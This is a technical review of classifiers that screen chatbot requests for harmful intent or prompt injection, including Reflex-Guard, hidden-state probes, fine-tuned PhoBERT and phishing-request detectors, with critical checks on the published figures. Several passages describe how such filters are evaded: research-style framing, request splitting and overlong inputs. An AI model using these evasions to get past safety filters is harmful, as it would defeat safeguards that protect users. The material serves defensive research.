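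Training sets the weights by repeated correction. Suppose a labeller marks the framed request as harmful and the developer adds it to the training data. Its score of 0.27 is 0.73 below the target of 1, so a simple version of the procedure adds 0.73 times the request's embedding to the weights and 0.73 to the constant. This raises the framed request's score to 0.61 and the plain harmful request's score from 0.88 to 0.96. The harmless request's score also rises, from 0.02 to 0.06, because its embedding resembles that of the framed request. Each correction moves the scores of similar texts, including harmless ones.

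Decision trees can express rules that combine numbers in the embedding, such as "a high first number matters only if the fortieth is low". Logistic regression cannot, because it adds up the contribution of each number separately. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual numbers and ends with a small positive or negative value. Boosting builds trees one after another and trains each new tree on the errors that the earlier ones left. It then adds up their values and usually turns the total into a probability with the same formula as above.

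### Reflex-Guard's seven classifiers

Ahmed and colleagues trained seven classifiers on the same 384-number embeddings. They used logistic regression, three modern boosting programs (HistGradientBoosting, LightGBM and XGBoost), the older boosting method AdaBoost, a random forest, which averages 500 independently trained trees, and k-nearest neighbours. K-nearest neighbours scores a new request by the share of harmful requests among the five training requests most similar to it.

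The paper, from August 2026, describes a collection of 30,568 prompts. The training set has 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-team data, in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave, and 13,000 harmless ones. The test set has 2,000 more harmless prompts and 2,568 harmful ones from three other collections: 968 disguised prompts written by people, 800 variants of 100 standard harmful requests, and 800 prompts made by paraphrasing 315 harmful requests in Bengali. The paper attributes all 15,000 harmless prompts to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions for comparing chatbots.

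The table gives results at a threshold of 0.25. The two time columns come from different parts of the paper, which describes both as the average end-to-end time per request.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | ROC AUC | Time in the latency test (ms) | Time in the efficiency ranking (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistGradientBoosting | 95.2% | 95.9% | 0.990 | 69.8 | 52.9 |
| LightGBM | 95.1% | 95.8% | 0.990 | 54.9 | 65.2 |
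| Logistic regression | 93.6% | 94.7% | 0.984 | 53.2 | 48.9 |
| XGBoost | 94.0% | 94.3% | 0.985 | 85.9 | 56.9 |
| Random forest | 93.0% | 95.2% | 0.984 | 194.0 | 179.7 |
| AdaBoost | 92.8% | 92.5% | 0.977 | 116.9 | 113.3 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 86.0% | 0.969 | 88.7 | 71.5 |

The boosted trees had the best recall, 95.9%, but this was only 1.2 points above logistic regression, so their more complicated rules helped little. K-nearest neighbours missed 14% of the harmful prompts. If its five neighbours count equally, a threshold of 0.25 flags any request with at least two harmful neighbours, so at least four of the five training prompts nearest to each missed prompt were harmless.

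The encoder takes 35.3 milliseconds, whichever classifier follows it. LightGBM adds 2.3 milliseconds and the random forest adds about 132. LightGBM is faster than HistGradientBoosting in one of the two time columns and slower in the other. Some requests took much longer than average. In the latency test of 100 prompts, half of the requests to the logistic regression version took less than 41 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile was 326. For HistGradientBoosting, the 99th percentile was 464. Both 99th percentiles are longer than the average quoted for Llama Guard 2, but the comparison is rough because that average comes from earlier work on different hardware.

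The efficiency ranking uses a score that the team devised:

$$\text{RES} = \frac{\text{recall}\times 100}{\log_2(\text{latency}+1)}$$

Logistic regression has the highest score, 16.79, and Llama Guard 2 has 11.90. The score doesn't count false alarms, so a program that blocked every message within one millisecond would have perfect recall and a score of 100. This makes the ranking a poor guide to which filter to install.

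### Sixty requests in a harmless frame

The team then tested HistGradientBoosting on disguised requests. It flagged all 60 requests with meaningless characters added, giving them an average score of 0.79. It flagged none of another 60, at the threshold of 0.25, that placed the harmful content inside a harmless-looking structure such as a research or teaching scenario.

This is what we would expect from the two-number example. Meaningless characters leave the embedding close to that of the plain request. But a research scenario has its own meaning, and a single vector has to represent both the scenario and the request inside it.

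When the team lowered the threshold to 0.03, the classifier reportedly caught all 60 framed requests and still flagged none of the 2,000 harmless prompts. Small increases in the threshold sharply reduced detection, to 75% at 0.04, 58% at 0.05 and none at 0.07. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using 0.03 only for messages whose wording matches a known frame and keeping 0.25 for everything else.

The result needs a further test before anyone relies on it. The team chose the 0.03 threshold using the same 60 requests on which it then reported success, but a threshold should be chosen on separate data. The team also reports no separate result for harmless requests framed the same way. A student who truthfully mentions a research project would trigger the lower threshold too, and could easily score above 0.03 on a sensitive subject.

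### Figures that do not fit together

Ahmed and colleagues report two results that conflict. They say no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, so at a threshold of 0.25 the classifier would have raised no false alarms and its precision would be 100%. But they report a precision of 95.2%, which on a test set of the size they describe means about 124 false alarms among the 2,000 harmless prompts. The two results must come from different classifiers or different prompts.

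There are two incompatible descriptions of the framed requests' scores. In one, most scored between 0.019 and 0.023, with an average of 0.05. Requests in that range would fall below a threshold of 0.03, yet the paper reports that this threshold caught every framed request. Catching them would take a threshold of 0.019 or lower, which would also flag at least one harmless prompt that scored 0.027. In the other description, 58% of the framed requests scored at least 0.05, which fits the average but not the narrow range. Both descriptions put the framed requests far below 0.25, so the finding that a frame hides a request from this classifier is much safer than the claim that a lower threshold solves the problem.

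The paper also reports 98.7% recall at a threshold of 0.03 and 99.1% at the default threshold, but its main table gives 95.9% for the default. Lowering a threshold can never reduce recall, so the 99.1% must be a mistake.

The composition of the test set is also doubtful. The prompts described are 56% harmful, but the precision, recall and accuracy reported for the classifiers in the main table together imply about 51%, the same proportion as in the full collection of 30,568 prompts. The team may therefore have drawn its test prompts at random from the whole collection. In that case, they came from the same sources as the training prompts, and the high scores are weaker evidence of how the classifiers handle unfamiliar requests. The paper calls these results "in-distribution", which would fit this explanation. The false positive rate of 5.4% given for logistic regression is also too low, since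 the reported precision and recall imply about 8% on the test set as described.

The most serious weakness is in the harmless prompts. *alpaca eval*, a documentation page for the testing tool EvalScope, gives the size of AlpacaEval as 805 prompts, but Ahmed and colleagues say they sampled 15,000 from it. Either most of the prompts came from somewhere else, or each appears about 19 times. That much repetition would put the same harmless prompts in both the training and test data, and a classifier that had memorised them would give them scores near zero. Even without repetition, a classifier can do well on such data by recognising the style of one source instead of harm.

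The Bengali prompts raise a similar worry. The encoder is an English model, and the training prompts were almost certainly in English. Yet if the test set is as described, HistGradientBoosting must have flagged at least 87% of the Bengali prompts to reach 95.9% recall, even if it caught every harmful English one. The test contains no harmless Bengali prompts, so the classifier may flag anything in Bengali. Ahmed and colleagues call their Bengali results preliminary and ask for larger tests in other languages.

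### Two studies from 2024

Ayub and Majumdar (2024) had already tried Reflex-Guard's method on a much larger collection of prompts in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*. They tried to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a developer's instructions to a chatbot. Prompt injection concerns a message's wording more than its purpose, so their results are only indirect evidence about harmful requests. They gathered 467,057 distinct prompts from six public datasets, of which 23.5% were malicious, and used a random 80% for training and the rest for testing. Before they removed duplicates, one dataset supplied 97% of the prompts.

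They compared three encoders and three classifiers. The table shows the ROC AUC of each combination.

| Encoder | Numbers per embedding | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
| GTE-large | 1,024 | 0.612 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| MiniLM | 384 | 0.608 | 0.687 | 0.730 |

Trees did clearly better than logistic regression here, and the choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of encoder. Ayub and Majumdar also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and found no clear boundary between malicious and harmless prompts. The plots made with the most common method kept only about a quarter of the variation in the data, so they could have missed a boundary in the full space. Logistic regression's weak results are better evidence that no simple boundary exists for this task. Reflex-Guard's logistic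 regression, however, reached 0.984, perhaps because its harmful and harmless prompts came from separate collections that are easy to tell apart.

The best combination tested, a random forest on OpenAI embeddings, had a reported precision and recall of about 87% each. These figures cannot be for the malicious prompts alone, because a classifier that caught 87% of them with that precision would have an ROC AUC of at least 0.83, and the reported value is 0.764. All the figures fit if the software averaged precision and recall over malicious and harmless prompts, weighted by the number of each, and calculated the ROC AUC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. In that case, the classifier caught about 56% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones.

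The comparison with four existing classifiers has a related problem. One of them has a recall of 98.8%, a precision of 76.2% and an ROC AUC of 0.500, which is no better than guessing. The recall and precision make sense only if the calculation treated harmless prompts as the class to find, because about 76% of the prompts were harmless and this classifier called nearly every prompt harmless. Ayub and Majumdar conclude that their own classifier has the best F1, 0.868 against 0.860 for the closest rival, but the two scores measure different things. The ROC AUC values are a fairer comparison and favour the new classifier by a wide margin, though it had the advantage of training on prompts from the same datasets as the test prompts.

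*Safe-Embed* examined the encoders themselves. Kim and colleagues trained no classifier and asked instead how far apart 11 encoders place harmful prompts and their benign look-alikes. The raw similarities were not comparable, because some encoders give high values to any two texts. Over random pairs of prompts, the average cosine similarity was 0.09 for one encoder and 0.72 for another. The researchers corrected for this with the average *m* over random pairs:

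$$\cos_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\cos - m}{1-m}$$

A raw similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.89 for the encoder with the average of 0.09 and 0.64 for the one with 0.72.

The first dataset has 250 pairs of ten types, mostly from the existing XSTest test. The encoders handled figurative language well, such as killing time at an airport, where the average similarity to the harmful counterpart was 0.36. They did badly on actions made harmless by their setting, such as a video game (0.59), and worst on historical questions (0.64). The embedding of a question about why Hitler attacked Poland is very close to that of a question about why he was right to do it. A filter built on these embeddings is therefore likely to confuse harmless requests from novelists, historians and people asking about games with harmful ones.

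For a second dataset, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make each of 939 harmful prompts harmless in five different ways by changing a few words. They then measured how similar each original was to the closest of its five rewrites. The average similarity ranged from 0.57 for the best encoder, which had 7 billion parameters, to 0.73 for the worst. Among four sizes of one encoder, larger ones separated the prompts better, with average similarity falling from 0.68 at 110 million parameters to 0.60 at 4.9 billion. In the example the researchers print, GPT-4 changed much more than a few words, turning a question about causing pain into questions about relieving it. Rewrites closer to the originals would probably have produced higher similarities.

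Two prompts can be highly similar and still separable. In the two-number example above, the framed request has a similarity of 0.8 with each of its neighbours, and different classifier weights could put the dividing line on either side of it. Training can use a small difference if it is consistent. The encoder's weakness matters more for methods that rely on similarity alone.

The researchers also tested whether harmful prompts of the same kind have similar embeddings. They sorted 939 prompts into 12 types of harm and counted how many of each prompt's ten nearest neighbors were of the same type. Requests for personal information and prompts that rely on stereotypes clustered well. Disinformation and hate speech did not, probably because they cover so many subjects. Two encoders that led general rankings of embedding quality did worse on this measure than a much smaller one with 110 million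 parameters. A developer who wants to classify kinds of harm should therefore test encoders on that task rather than rely on general rankings.

### Comparing requests with stored examples

An operator can also use embeddings without training a classifier. *Safe-Embed* and *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) both describe similarity search. The operator collects known harmful prompts, embeds them and stores the vectors. The system embeds each new request with the same encoder and flags it if its similarity to any stored prompt exceeds a threshold:

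$$\max_i\ \cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{h}_i) \geq \tau$$

Here **h**ᵢ is a stored harmful prompt and τ is the threshold. When a new kind of attack appears, the operator can add an example to cover it without retraining. A reviewer can also see which stored prompt caused a flag.

The method's coverage depends on the encoder. If the stored prompt is the plain harmful request from the invented example, the framed version has a similarity of 0.8 to it and gets past a threshold of 0.85, one of the values BAAI suggests as a starting point. A threshold of 0.75 would block it, but would probably also block many benign prompts that resemble the stored one. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* lists language independence among the method's advantages, but this holds only if the encoder places a translation close to its original, which an English-only encoder is not trained to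 do.

The reverse arrangement stores harmless texts and flags whatever is unlike them. *Trust The Typical* (2026) draws a ball around each harmless example, just large enough to contain a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, and treats the combined balls as the normal region. This needs no harmful examples, which is useful for self-harm, where they are scarce. But the method detects unusual text, which may not be harmful. On a service where most people ask about programming, it would flag a message from someone in distress and miss a harmful request that reads like ordinary work.

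Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, detect injected instructions in emails by comparing each email's embedding with that of a clean version and flagging the email if the two are too far apart. The system caught 82% of the injected emails with an ordinary sentence encoder and about 95% with three encoders built from large language models. The average false positive rate was 2.9%. Although the title calls the method zero-shot, the team first trained each encoder on pairs of clean and injected emails. The method suits documents that have a known original, but a chatbot user's message has none, so screening ordinary requests this way would require some way to guess what a clean version would have been.

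### Classifiers on a chatbot's hidden states

A chatbot also turns text into vectors as it reads. These internal vectors, its hidden states, can replace the separate encoder. At each token, a linear probe applies the same weighted sum as logistic regression:

$$z_t = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi}_t + b$$

Here **ψ**ₜ contains the chatbot's hidden states at token *t*, often from every layer of the model. The chatbot computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe on a chatbot with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than even a small separate classifier. In its tests on disguised requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, probes were about as hard to get past as separately fine-tuned classifiers. Those tests used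 a fixed set of attacks, so they do not show how well probes resist an attacker who adapts to them.

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* used a six-layer network to sort prompts by wording and intent from the chatbot's final hidden states. On intent alone, the network separated harmful from harmless prompts with a ROC AUC of 0.981. Despite the paper's title, this result does not show that a linear probe would do as well, because the network had six layers.

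Probes also overreact to alarming words, a weakness that labelled training data can produce. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trace part of the problem to how developers train probes. Labels apply to a whole conversation, but the probe scores each token, so training has to combine the token scores into one. Common methods give most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few technical terms can decide the result and make a harmless discussion between biologists look dangerous. The problem persisted even when the training data included plenty of harmless expert text.

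The method averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest windows, so that no single term can dominate. During training, it also penalises scores that jump up and down within harmless conversations. On conversations about weapons of mass destruction, the share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false positive rate rose by 35.55% relative to the best earlier probes. ROC AUC rose from 0.974 to roughly 0.982, which removed about 31% of the remaining shortfall. A small change in ROC AUC can make a large practical difference because filters operate at low false positive rates. On shorter conversations from a broader domain, the gain over the same kind of earlier probe was about one point or less, and some simpler probes did slightly better.

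Hidden states may also help detect harmful intent in encoded text. He et al. trained chatbots to understand messages written in new character-level codes. Probes developed for the original chatbots still detected harmful intent in those messages, with an ROC AUC of up to 0.9885. Once a chatbot can read a code, its hidden states apparently represent the content, whereas Reflex-Guard has to recognise the code and decode the text first.

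To use a probe, an operator needs access to the chatbot's internal computations and has to train a new probe for each new model. Companies that run their own models can do this. A hospital or bank that buys access to someone else's chatbot usually receives only its text, so it needs a filter that works from the request alone.

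## Fine-tuning PhoBERT and other encoders to classify intent

Training a filter such as Reflex-Guard changes the small classifier but not the encoder. Fine-tuning trains both together on labelled requests, so the encoder's vectors come to reflect the difference between harmful and harmless requests. If a pretrained encoder places a harmful request with a research cover story close to a genuine research question, fine-tuning can move the two apart, as long as the training data contain enough examples of both.

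### From token vectors to category scores

BERT and related models update their token vectors in a stack of layers. The common "base" size has 12 layers, and each vector has 768 numbers. The software adds a marker at each end of the text. The opening marker's vector can take in information from the rest of the text at every layer, and the classifier uses its final version, **h**₀, to represent the whole request.

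The developer adds a new output layer, which has one list of weights and one constant for each category *c*:

$$z_c = \mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{h}_0 + b_c$$

With four categories this layer has 4 × 769 = 3,076 numbers, a tiny addition to an encoder with over 100 million. (The standard software for RoBERTa-type models puts one more small layer before it.) The results, *z*, can be any positive or negative numbers. If each request gets exactly one category, the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

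$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If a request can have several labels, the classifier instead puts each *z* separately through a sigmoid, the function logistic regression uses to get a probability.

A model's name does not reliably show whether it is a multi-label classifier. huyleit's *PhoBERT Multi-Label Contextual Text Moderation (v1.1)* documents a Vietnamese filter for social-media posts, but its example code applies softmax to four labels, so a post cannot get a high probability for both hate speech and emotional crisis.

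### How training changes every layer

Training needs a measure of how wrong each prediction is. For softmax, the usual choice is cross-entropy, here with a weight *a* for each category:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_i a_{y_i}\log p_{i,y_i}}{\sum_i a_{y_i}}$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the correct category of request *i*, and *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to that category. A probability of 0.9 for the correct category costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate the total. With sigmoids, each label adds a penalty of its own:

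$$L_c = -\left[a_c\,y_c\log p_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-p_c)\right]$$

In this version *y* is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it does not.

The weights compensate for rare categories. A common rule divides the number of examples *N* by the number of categories *K* times the number of examples in the category:

$$a_c = \frac{N}{K\,n_c}$$

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled requests: 9,000 harmless, 500 about cyberattacks, 400 asking for illegal instructions and 100 about self-harm. Inverse-frequency weighting gives self-harm a weight of 25 and harmless requests a weight of 0.28, so one self-harm example counts as much as 90 harmless ones. The classifier may then memorise the 100 self-harm examples. It also learns as if all four categories were equally common, so its scores for rare categories come out too high. Fewer than half of the requests that score 0.5 for self-harm would concern self-harm.

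As with logistic regression, the correction at the output layer depends on the gap between each score and its target, which is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c$$

Fine-tuning continues the calculation backwards through the layers and works out how the penalty would change with every number θ in the encoder. It then moves each of them a little in the direction that reduces the penalty:

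$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

The learning rate η is usually between 0.000005 and 0.00002. Larger steps would damage what the encoder learned about the language in pretraining. Before adding the output layer, some developers continue the encoder's original training on unlabelled text from their own service. This may help where users' writing is very different from the books and news articles in the original training text.

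### PhoBERT

*PhoBERT* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2020) introduced the first large public encoders trained only on Vietnamese. The models follow RoBERTa, a version of BERT with a better training procedure, and learn by predicting hidden tokens. The base model has 135 million parameters and the large one has 370 million. They were trained on 20 GB of text, about 1 GB from Vietnamese Wikipedia and 19 GB from news articles. The researchers produced the news portion by removing duplicate and similar articles from a 50 GB collection. Training on four graphics processors took three weeks for the base model and five for the large one. According to VinAI's documentation, a later base model, *phobert-base-v2*, was trained on another 120 GB of text from OSCAR, a collection of web pages. Its training text probably includes more informal writing, which matters for a filter that receives chat messages.

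Unlike most encoders, PhoBERT was trained on text that had first been segmented into words. Written Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, and most words in the dictionary have at least two syllables, so Nguyen and Nguyen used RDRSegmenter to join the syllables of each word with underscores. They then split rare words into smaller pieces, using a vocabulary of 64,000 entries. According to *Is word segmentation necessary for Vietnamese sentiment classification?* (2023), many Vietnamese projects segment their text in advance, but some use a multilingual encoder that does not require it.

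The main alternative to PhoBERT in 2020 was XLM-R, a multilingual encoder. Nguyen and Nguyen fine-tuned both and compared them on several tasks, including these three. For PhoBERT, they set the learning rate to 0.00001, stopped training after five passes through the data without improvement, and averaged the results of five runs.

| | PhoBERT base | PhoBERT large | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
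| Parameters | 135 million | 370 million | 250 million | 560 million |
| Vietnamese training text | 20 GB | 20 GB | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| Parts of speech, accuracy | 96.7% | 96.8% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Finding names, F1 | 93.6% | 94.7% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Inference, accuracy | 78.5% | 80.0% | 75.4% | 79.7% |

PhoBERT scored higher in each comparison between models of the same size, despite having fewer parameters and less Vietnamese training text. The inference task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, is the closest of the three to intent classification because the label depends on the meaning of a whole text. The large PhoBERT was only 0.3 points ahead on that task. XLM-R large reached 83.4% when fine-tuned on inference examples in 15 languages instead of Vietnamese alone. Nguyen and Nguyen set that result aside because it used more training data, but it matters to developers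 of a Vietnamese filter. Labelled harmful requests are much easier to find in English, and a multilingual encoder can learn from them directly.

The comparison does not show how much word segmentation contributed either, because PhoBERT and XLM-R also differ in size, language and training text.

### One sentence from text to score

Nguyen and Nguyen illustrate segmentation with the sentence "Tôi là một nghiên cứu viên" (I am a researcher), which a chatbot user might well put before a sensitive question. The sentence has six syllables but four words. The table shows how an invented intent classifier processes it, first with correct segmentation and then with none. The table assumes that every unit is in PhoBERT's vocabulary, since the tokeniser would split an unknown word further.

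| Step | Correct segmentation | No segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Tôi, là, một, nghiên_cứu_viên | Tôi, là, một, nghiên, cứu, viên |
| Tokens with both markers | 6 | 8 |
| Outputs: harmless, self-harm, cyberattack, illegal instructions | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| Softmax scores | 0.81, 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.53, 0.20, 0.20, 0.07 |
| Total for the harmful categories | 0.19 | 0.47 |

With a threshold of 0.25 on the total, the filter would pass the first version and flag the second, though the user typed the same words. On its own, "nghiên" can mean an ink slab, "cứu" means to rescue, and "viên" is a counting word for small solid things such as pills. In a classifier trained to detect distress and overdoses, "cứu" and "viên" could push the score in the wrong direction.

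The scores exaggerate what would usually happen. PhoBERT's layers can combine neighbouring syllables, and its original training text must have contained some of the segmenter's mistakes. The model can also adapt to unsegmented text if a developer uses it for both fine-tuning and the live filter. Errors are more likely when the two differ, for example when the developer segments the training data but the live system skips that step. The software accepts either form without warning. huyleit's example code passes unsegmented text to PhoBERT's tokeniser, so anyone who copies it should first find out how the training data were prepared.

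Segmenters also make mistakes when they run, and are likely to make more on chat messages, with their slang, typing errors and missing accents, than on edited prose.

### Requests longer than the limit

PhoBERT accepts at most 256 tokens, including two for the start and end markers. VinAI's table lists this limit for all three versions, and the tokeniser settings for *phobert-base* confirm it for that version. The news and Wikipedia sentences in PhoBERT's training data averaged 24.4 tokens, so about ten of them would fit. Many chatbot requests are shorter than the limit, but a user who pastes in a document or wraps a request in a long story can exceed it.

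Developers sometimes set an even lower limit to save time, and huyleit's example code cuts posts at 128 tokens. A short limit may be fine for social-media posts, but it makes the software more likely to cut off the harmful part of a request.

Scoring a long request in pieces avoids the cut but causes more false alarms. If each piece has a false positive rate *f*, the errors are independent and one flagged piece is enough, the filter flags a harmless request of *n* pieces with a probability of

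$$1-(1-f)^n$$

For a false positive rate of 1% per piece, the results are as follows.

| Pieces | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 8 | 7.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% |

Errors on pieces of the same document are rarely independent. If one page of a toxicology textbook triggers the filter, the next page probably will too, so a few documents account for many of the false alarms. With eight pieces and a 1% false positive rate on each, the rate for whole documents could be anywhere from 1%, if all the errors fall on the same documents, to 8%, if no document has more than one. If errors were independent, the operator could keep the document rate at 1% by raising the threshold until each piece had a false positive rate of about 0.13%, but would lose some recall.

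Splitting can also divide a harmful request between two pieces. Overlapping the pieces reduces this risk but requires more checks. A text of 2,032 tokens fills eight pieces of 254, or 15 if each piece overlaps the previous one by half, which raises the calculated false-alarm rate from 7.7% to 14.0%. Overlap doesn't help when the purpose is clear only from the whole text, as when one passage describes a person and a much later one asks for messages to send them. An encoder with a longer input limit, or a guard model that can process the full text, suits such requests better.

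### Frozen vectors compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes more computation than training a small classifier on frozen vectors, so a developer needs to know how much it improves the results. Đào, Ngô and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning-Based System for Detecting Inappropriate Language in Vietnamese Text*, compared the two on 300,000 Vietnamese social-media comments, balanced between the classes. They trained five lightweight neural networks on frozen PhoBERT vectors, and the best had an F1 of 91.74%. A sixth model, in which they also fine-tuned the top 40% of PhoBERT's layers, had an F1 of 92.82%.

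The gain of 1.08 points closed about an eighth of the gap to a perfect score. That helps on a service with millions of comments, but it is small enough that a team with little computing power could reasonably choose the frozen version. Frozen vectors also let a service that runs several classifiers use the output of a single encoder pass for all of them.

The comparison probably understates what fine-tuning can add. The lightweight networks were recurrent and attention-based models, which are considerably more powerful than the logistic regression many embedding filters use, and the fine-tuned model kept 60% of its layers frozen. There is also some doubt about how the text was prepared, because Đào and colleagues credit part of their success to "syllable-level tokenization", although PhoBERT was trained on text segmented into words. They also report gains of 21 to 30 points over earlier Vietnamese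 work, which may come more from different data than from a better model.

The study is weak evidence about requests to chatbots. In hate speech the comment itself is the harm, and it often contains an insult that a frozen vector can capture. A harmful request may be polite and contain no offensive word, and a benign request may share most of its vocabulary, so fine-tuning could matter more for requests than for comments. It could also matter less, because most developers have far fewer than 300,000 labelled examples for harmful requests, and a large encoder can memorise a training set of a few thousand. The people who wrote the comments also weren't trying to persuade a chatbot to do something it would refuse.

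### Requests for phishing material

The most direct evidence on using fine-tuned encoders to detect cyberattack requests comes from studies of phishing, in which criminals pose as a trusted person or company to obtain passwords or money. These studies classify requests to write phishing messages or build fake websites, not the messages themselves. They use only English encoders.

The earliest of these papers, *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (2023), trained RoBERTa on single prompts and tested it on partial sequences of prompts that an attacker might send one at a time. On 597 phishing sequences and 635 harmless ones, accuracy, precision, recall and F1 were all 0.96. The researchers also trained a version on partial sequences but judged the single-prompt version best for early detection. *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025) applies the same approach to five encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa,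 which label each prompt before the chatbot responds.

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, studied requests for deceptive emails aimed at a particular person. They wrote 35 malicious prompts, and GPT-4 turned each into 50 variants, giving 1,750. For harmless examples, GPT-4 wrote 2,000 prompts that would reproduce ordinary office emails from the Enron collection. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 81% of the prompts caught 168 of the 175 malicious prompts in the test set, a recall of 96%, and flagged none of the 200 harmless ones.

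Those 175 prompts were variants of the same 35 originals as the training prompts. Unless the team kept all variants of an original in the same split, which the paper does not mention, nearly every test prompt had close variants in the training data. The harmless prompts were also easy to classify, since they asked for routine business emails. A company's request for a realistic fake email to train staff would be much harder. In an additional test, the classifier flagged all 175 new malicious prompts from five language models, but that test included no harmless prompts.

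An attacker may avoid sending the whole request at once, so the team also built a classifier for prompts that grow sentence by sentence. They split the 3,750 prompts into 29,109 sentences, and three language models voted on whether each was malicious. The vote matched human judgement in 99 of 100 sampled cases. The researchers then rebuilt each prompt one sentence at a time and labelled the text malicious from the first malicious sentence onwards. They chose the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large because its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) was 3.2% better than RoBERTa's.

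They trained it with focal loss, which multiplies each example's cross-entropy loss by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct class. With γ = 2, an example with *p* = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one with *p* = 0.1 keeps 81%, so training concentrates on the hard examples.

| Partial prompts | Number | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 22,685 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
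| Harmless | 23,294 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The macro-F1 was 0.945. A recall of 0.92 for harmless text means the classifier flagged 8% of it, or about 1,860 partial prompts. A complete prompt has nearly eight sentences on average, so a live system would check a harmless one about eight times. If the errors were independent, 49% of harmless prompts would trigger a false alarm. The real figure must be lower, since each check covers almost the same text as the one before, but it is probably well above 8%. The paper gives no rate for complete prompts.

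The size of the test set is hard to explain. Adding sentences one at a time produces one partial prompt per sentence, so there should be 29,109 in total and about a tenth of that for testing, but the reported results cover 45,979. The team may also have built fragments in some other way, or the count may include training text, which would inflate the results. The labelling rule also depends on at least one sentence looking malicious. If an attacker splits a request into steps that each look innocent, every partial prompt is labelled "harmless" and the classifier learns to let the request through.

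Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also tested three general guard models. With their default instructions, the models caught between 0% and 19.2% of the 1,750 malicious prompts. After the researchers added a description of the attack and three examples, the models caught between 84.3% and 96.0%. The description listed the stages the team had used to construct the prompts, so it came close to giving the models the answers. Still, someone can write such a description in an afternoon, while an encoder needs labelled examples and another round of training.

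### GuardPhish and the problem of who wrote the prompts

Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026), in *GuardPhish*, built a much larger set of 70,015 prompts about fraudulent websites, emails, text messages and phone scripts, half of them harmless. Five open language models labelled every prompt, and human experts decided the label for 2,889 on which the models did not agree. The paper describes agreement as at least three matching votes out of five, but five yes-or-no votes always include three that match, so the actual rule must have been stricter or some votes must have been invalid.

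The team fine-tuned five encoders on 60% of the prompts, validated them on 20% and tested them on the remaining 20%, about 14,000 prompts. The last column is calculated from the accuracy.

| Encoder | Accuracy | Approximate errors |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 98.27% | 242 |
| BERT | 98.02% | 277 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 97.99% | 281 |
| RoBERTa | 97.57% | 340 |
| ALBERT | 95.52% | 627 |

DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with half as many layers, came first. Its lead over BERT is only 35 prompts and could disappear with a different random split, but the result suggests that a larger encoder does not improve results on this dataset.

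One reason may be that the dataset is easier than it looks. GPT-4o mini wrote the phishing prompts for websites, emails and text messages, while xAI's Grok wrote the harmless ones, so a classifier could score well by telling the two models' styles apart. Grok wrote both the phishing and the harmless phone prompts, so accuracy on those alone would be a useful check, but the paper reports only overall figures. The prompts also came from templates with synonyms and rearranged clauses, and a random split puts versions of the same template in both the training and test sets. Mishra and colleagues give no evidence that the encoders would do as well on requests from real people.

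The study provides better evidence for using a separate classifier. Phi-3, one of the five labelling models, missed only 0.79% of the phishing prompts when asked to classify them. When given 800 prompts as ordinary requests, it produced usable phishing material for between 82% and 91.5%, depending on the type. The two conditions were very different, because the labelling instructions contained detailed definitions and told the models to answer "phishing" when in doubt. Even so, a model that can recognise a harmful request will not necessarily refuse it, which is why Mishra and colleagues propose their encoders as filters.

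### Prompt Guard 2

Meta's current Prompt Guard models are fine-tuned encoders that anyone can download under Meta's licence. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes two sizes, one with 86 million parameters built on a multilingual DeBERTa and one with 22 million built on a small English DeBERTa. Both return "benign" or "malicious", where "malicious" means an explicit attempt to override a developer's or user's instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. Because the label depends on a request's wording rather than its purpose, Prompt Guard can complement an intent classifier but cannot replace one.

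The training data combined public datasets of harmless web text, ordinary prompts and attacks with attacks Meta had generated itself and examples that had exposed weaknesses in earlier versions. Meta also changed the tokeniser to handle extra spaces and broken-up words. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped the label because it was too broad to be useful.

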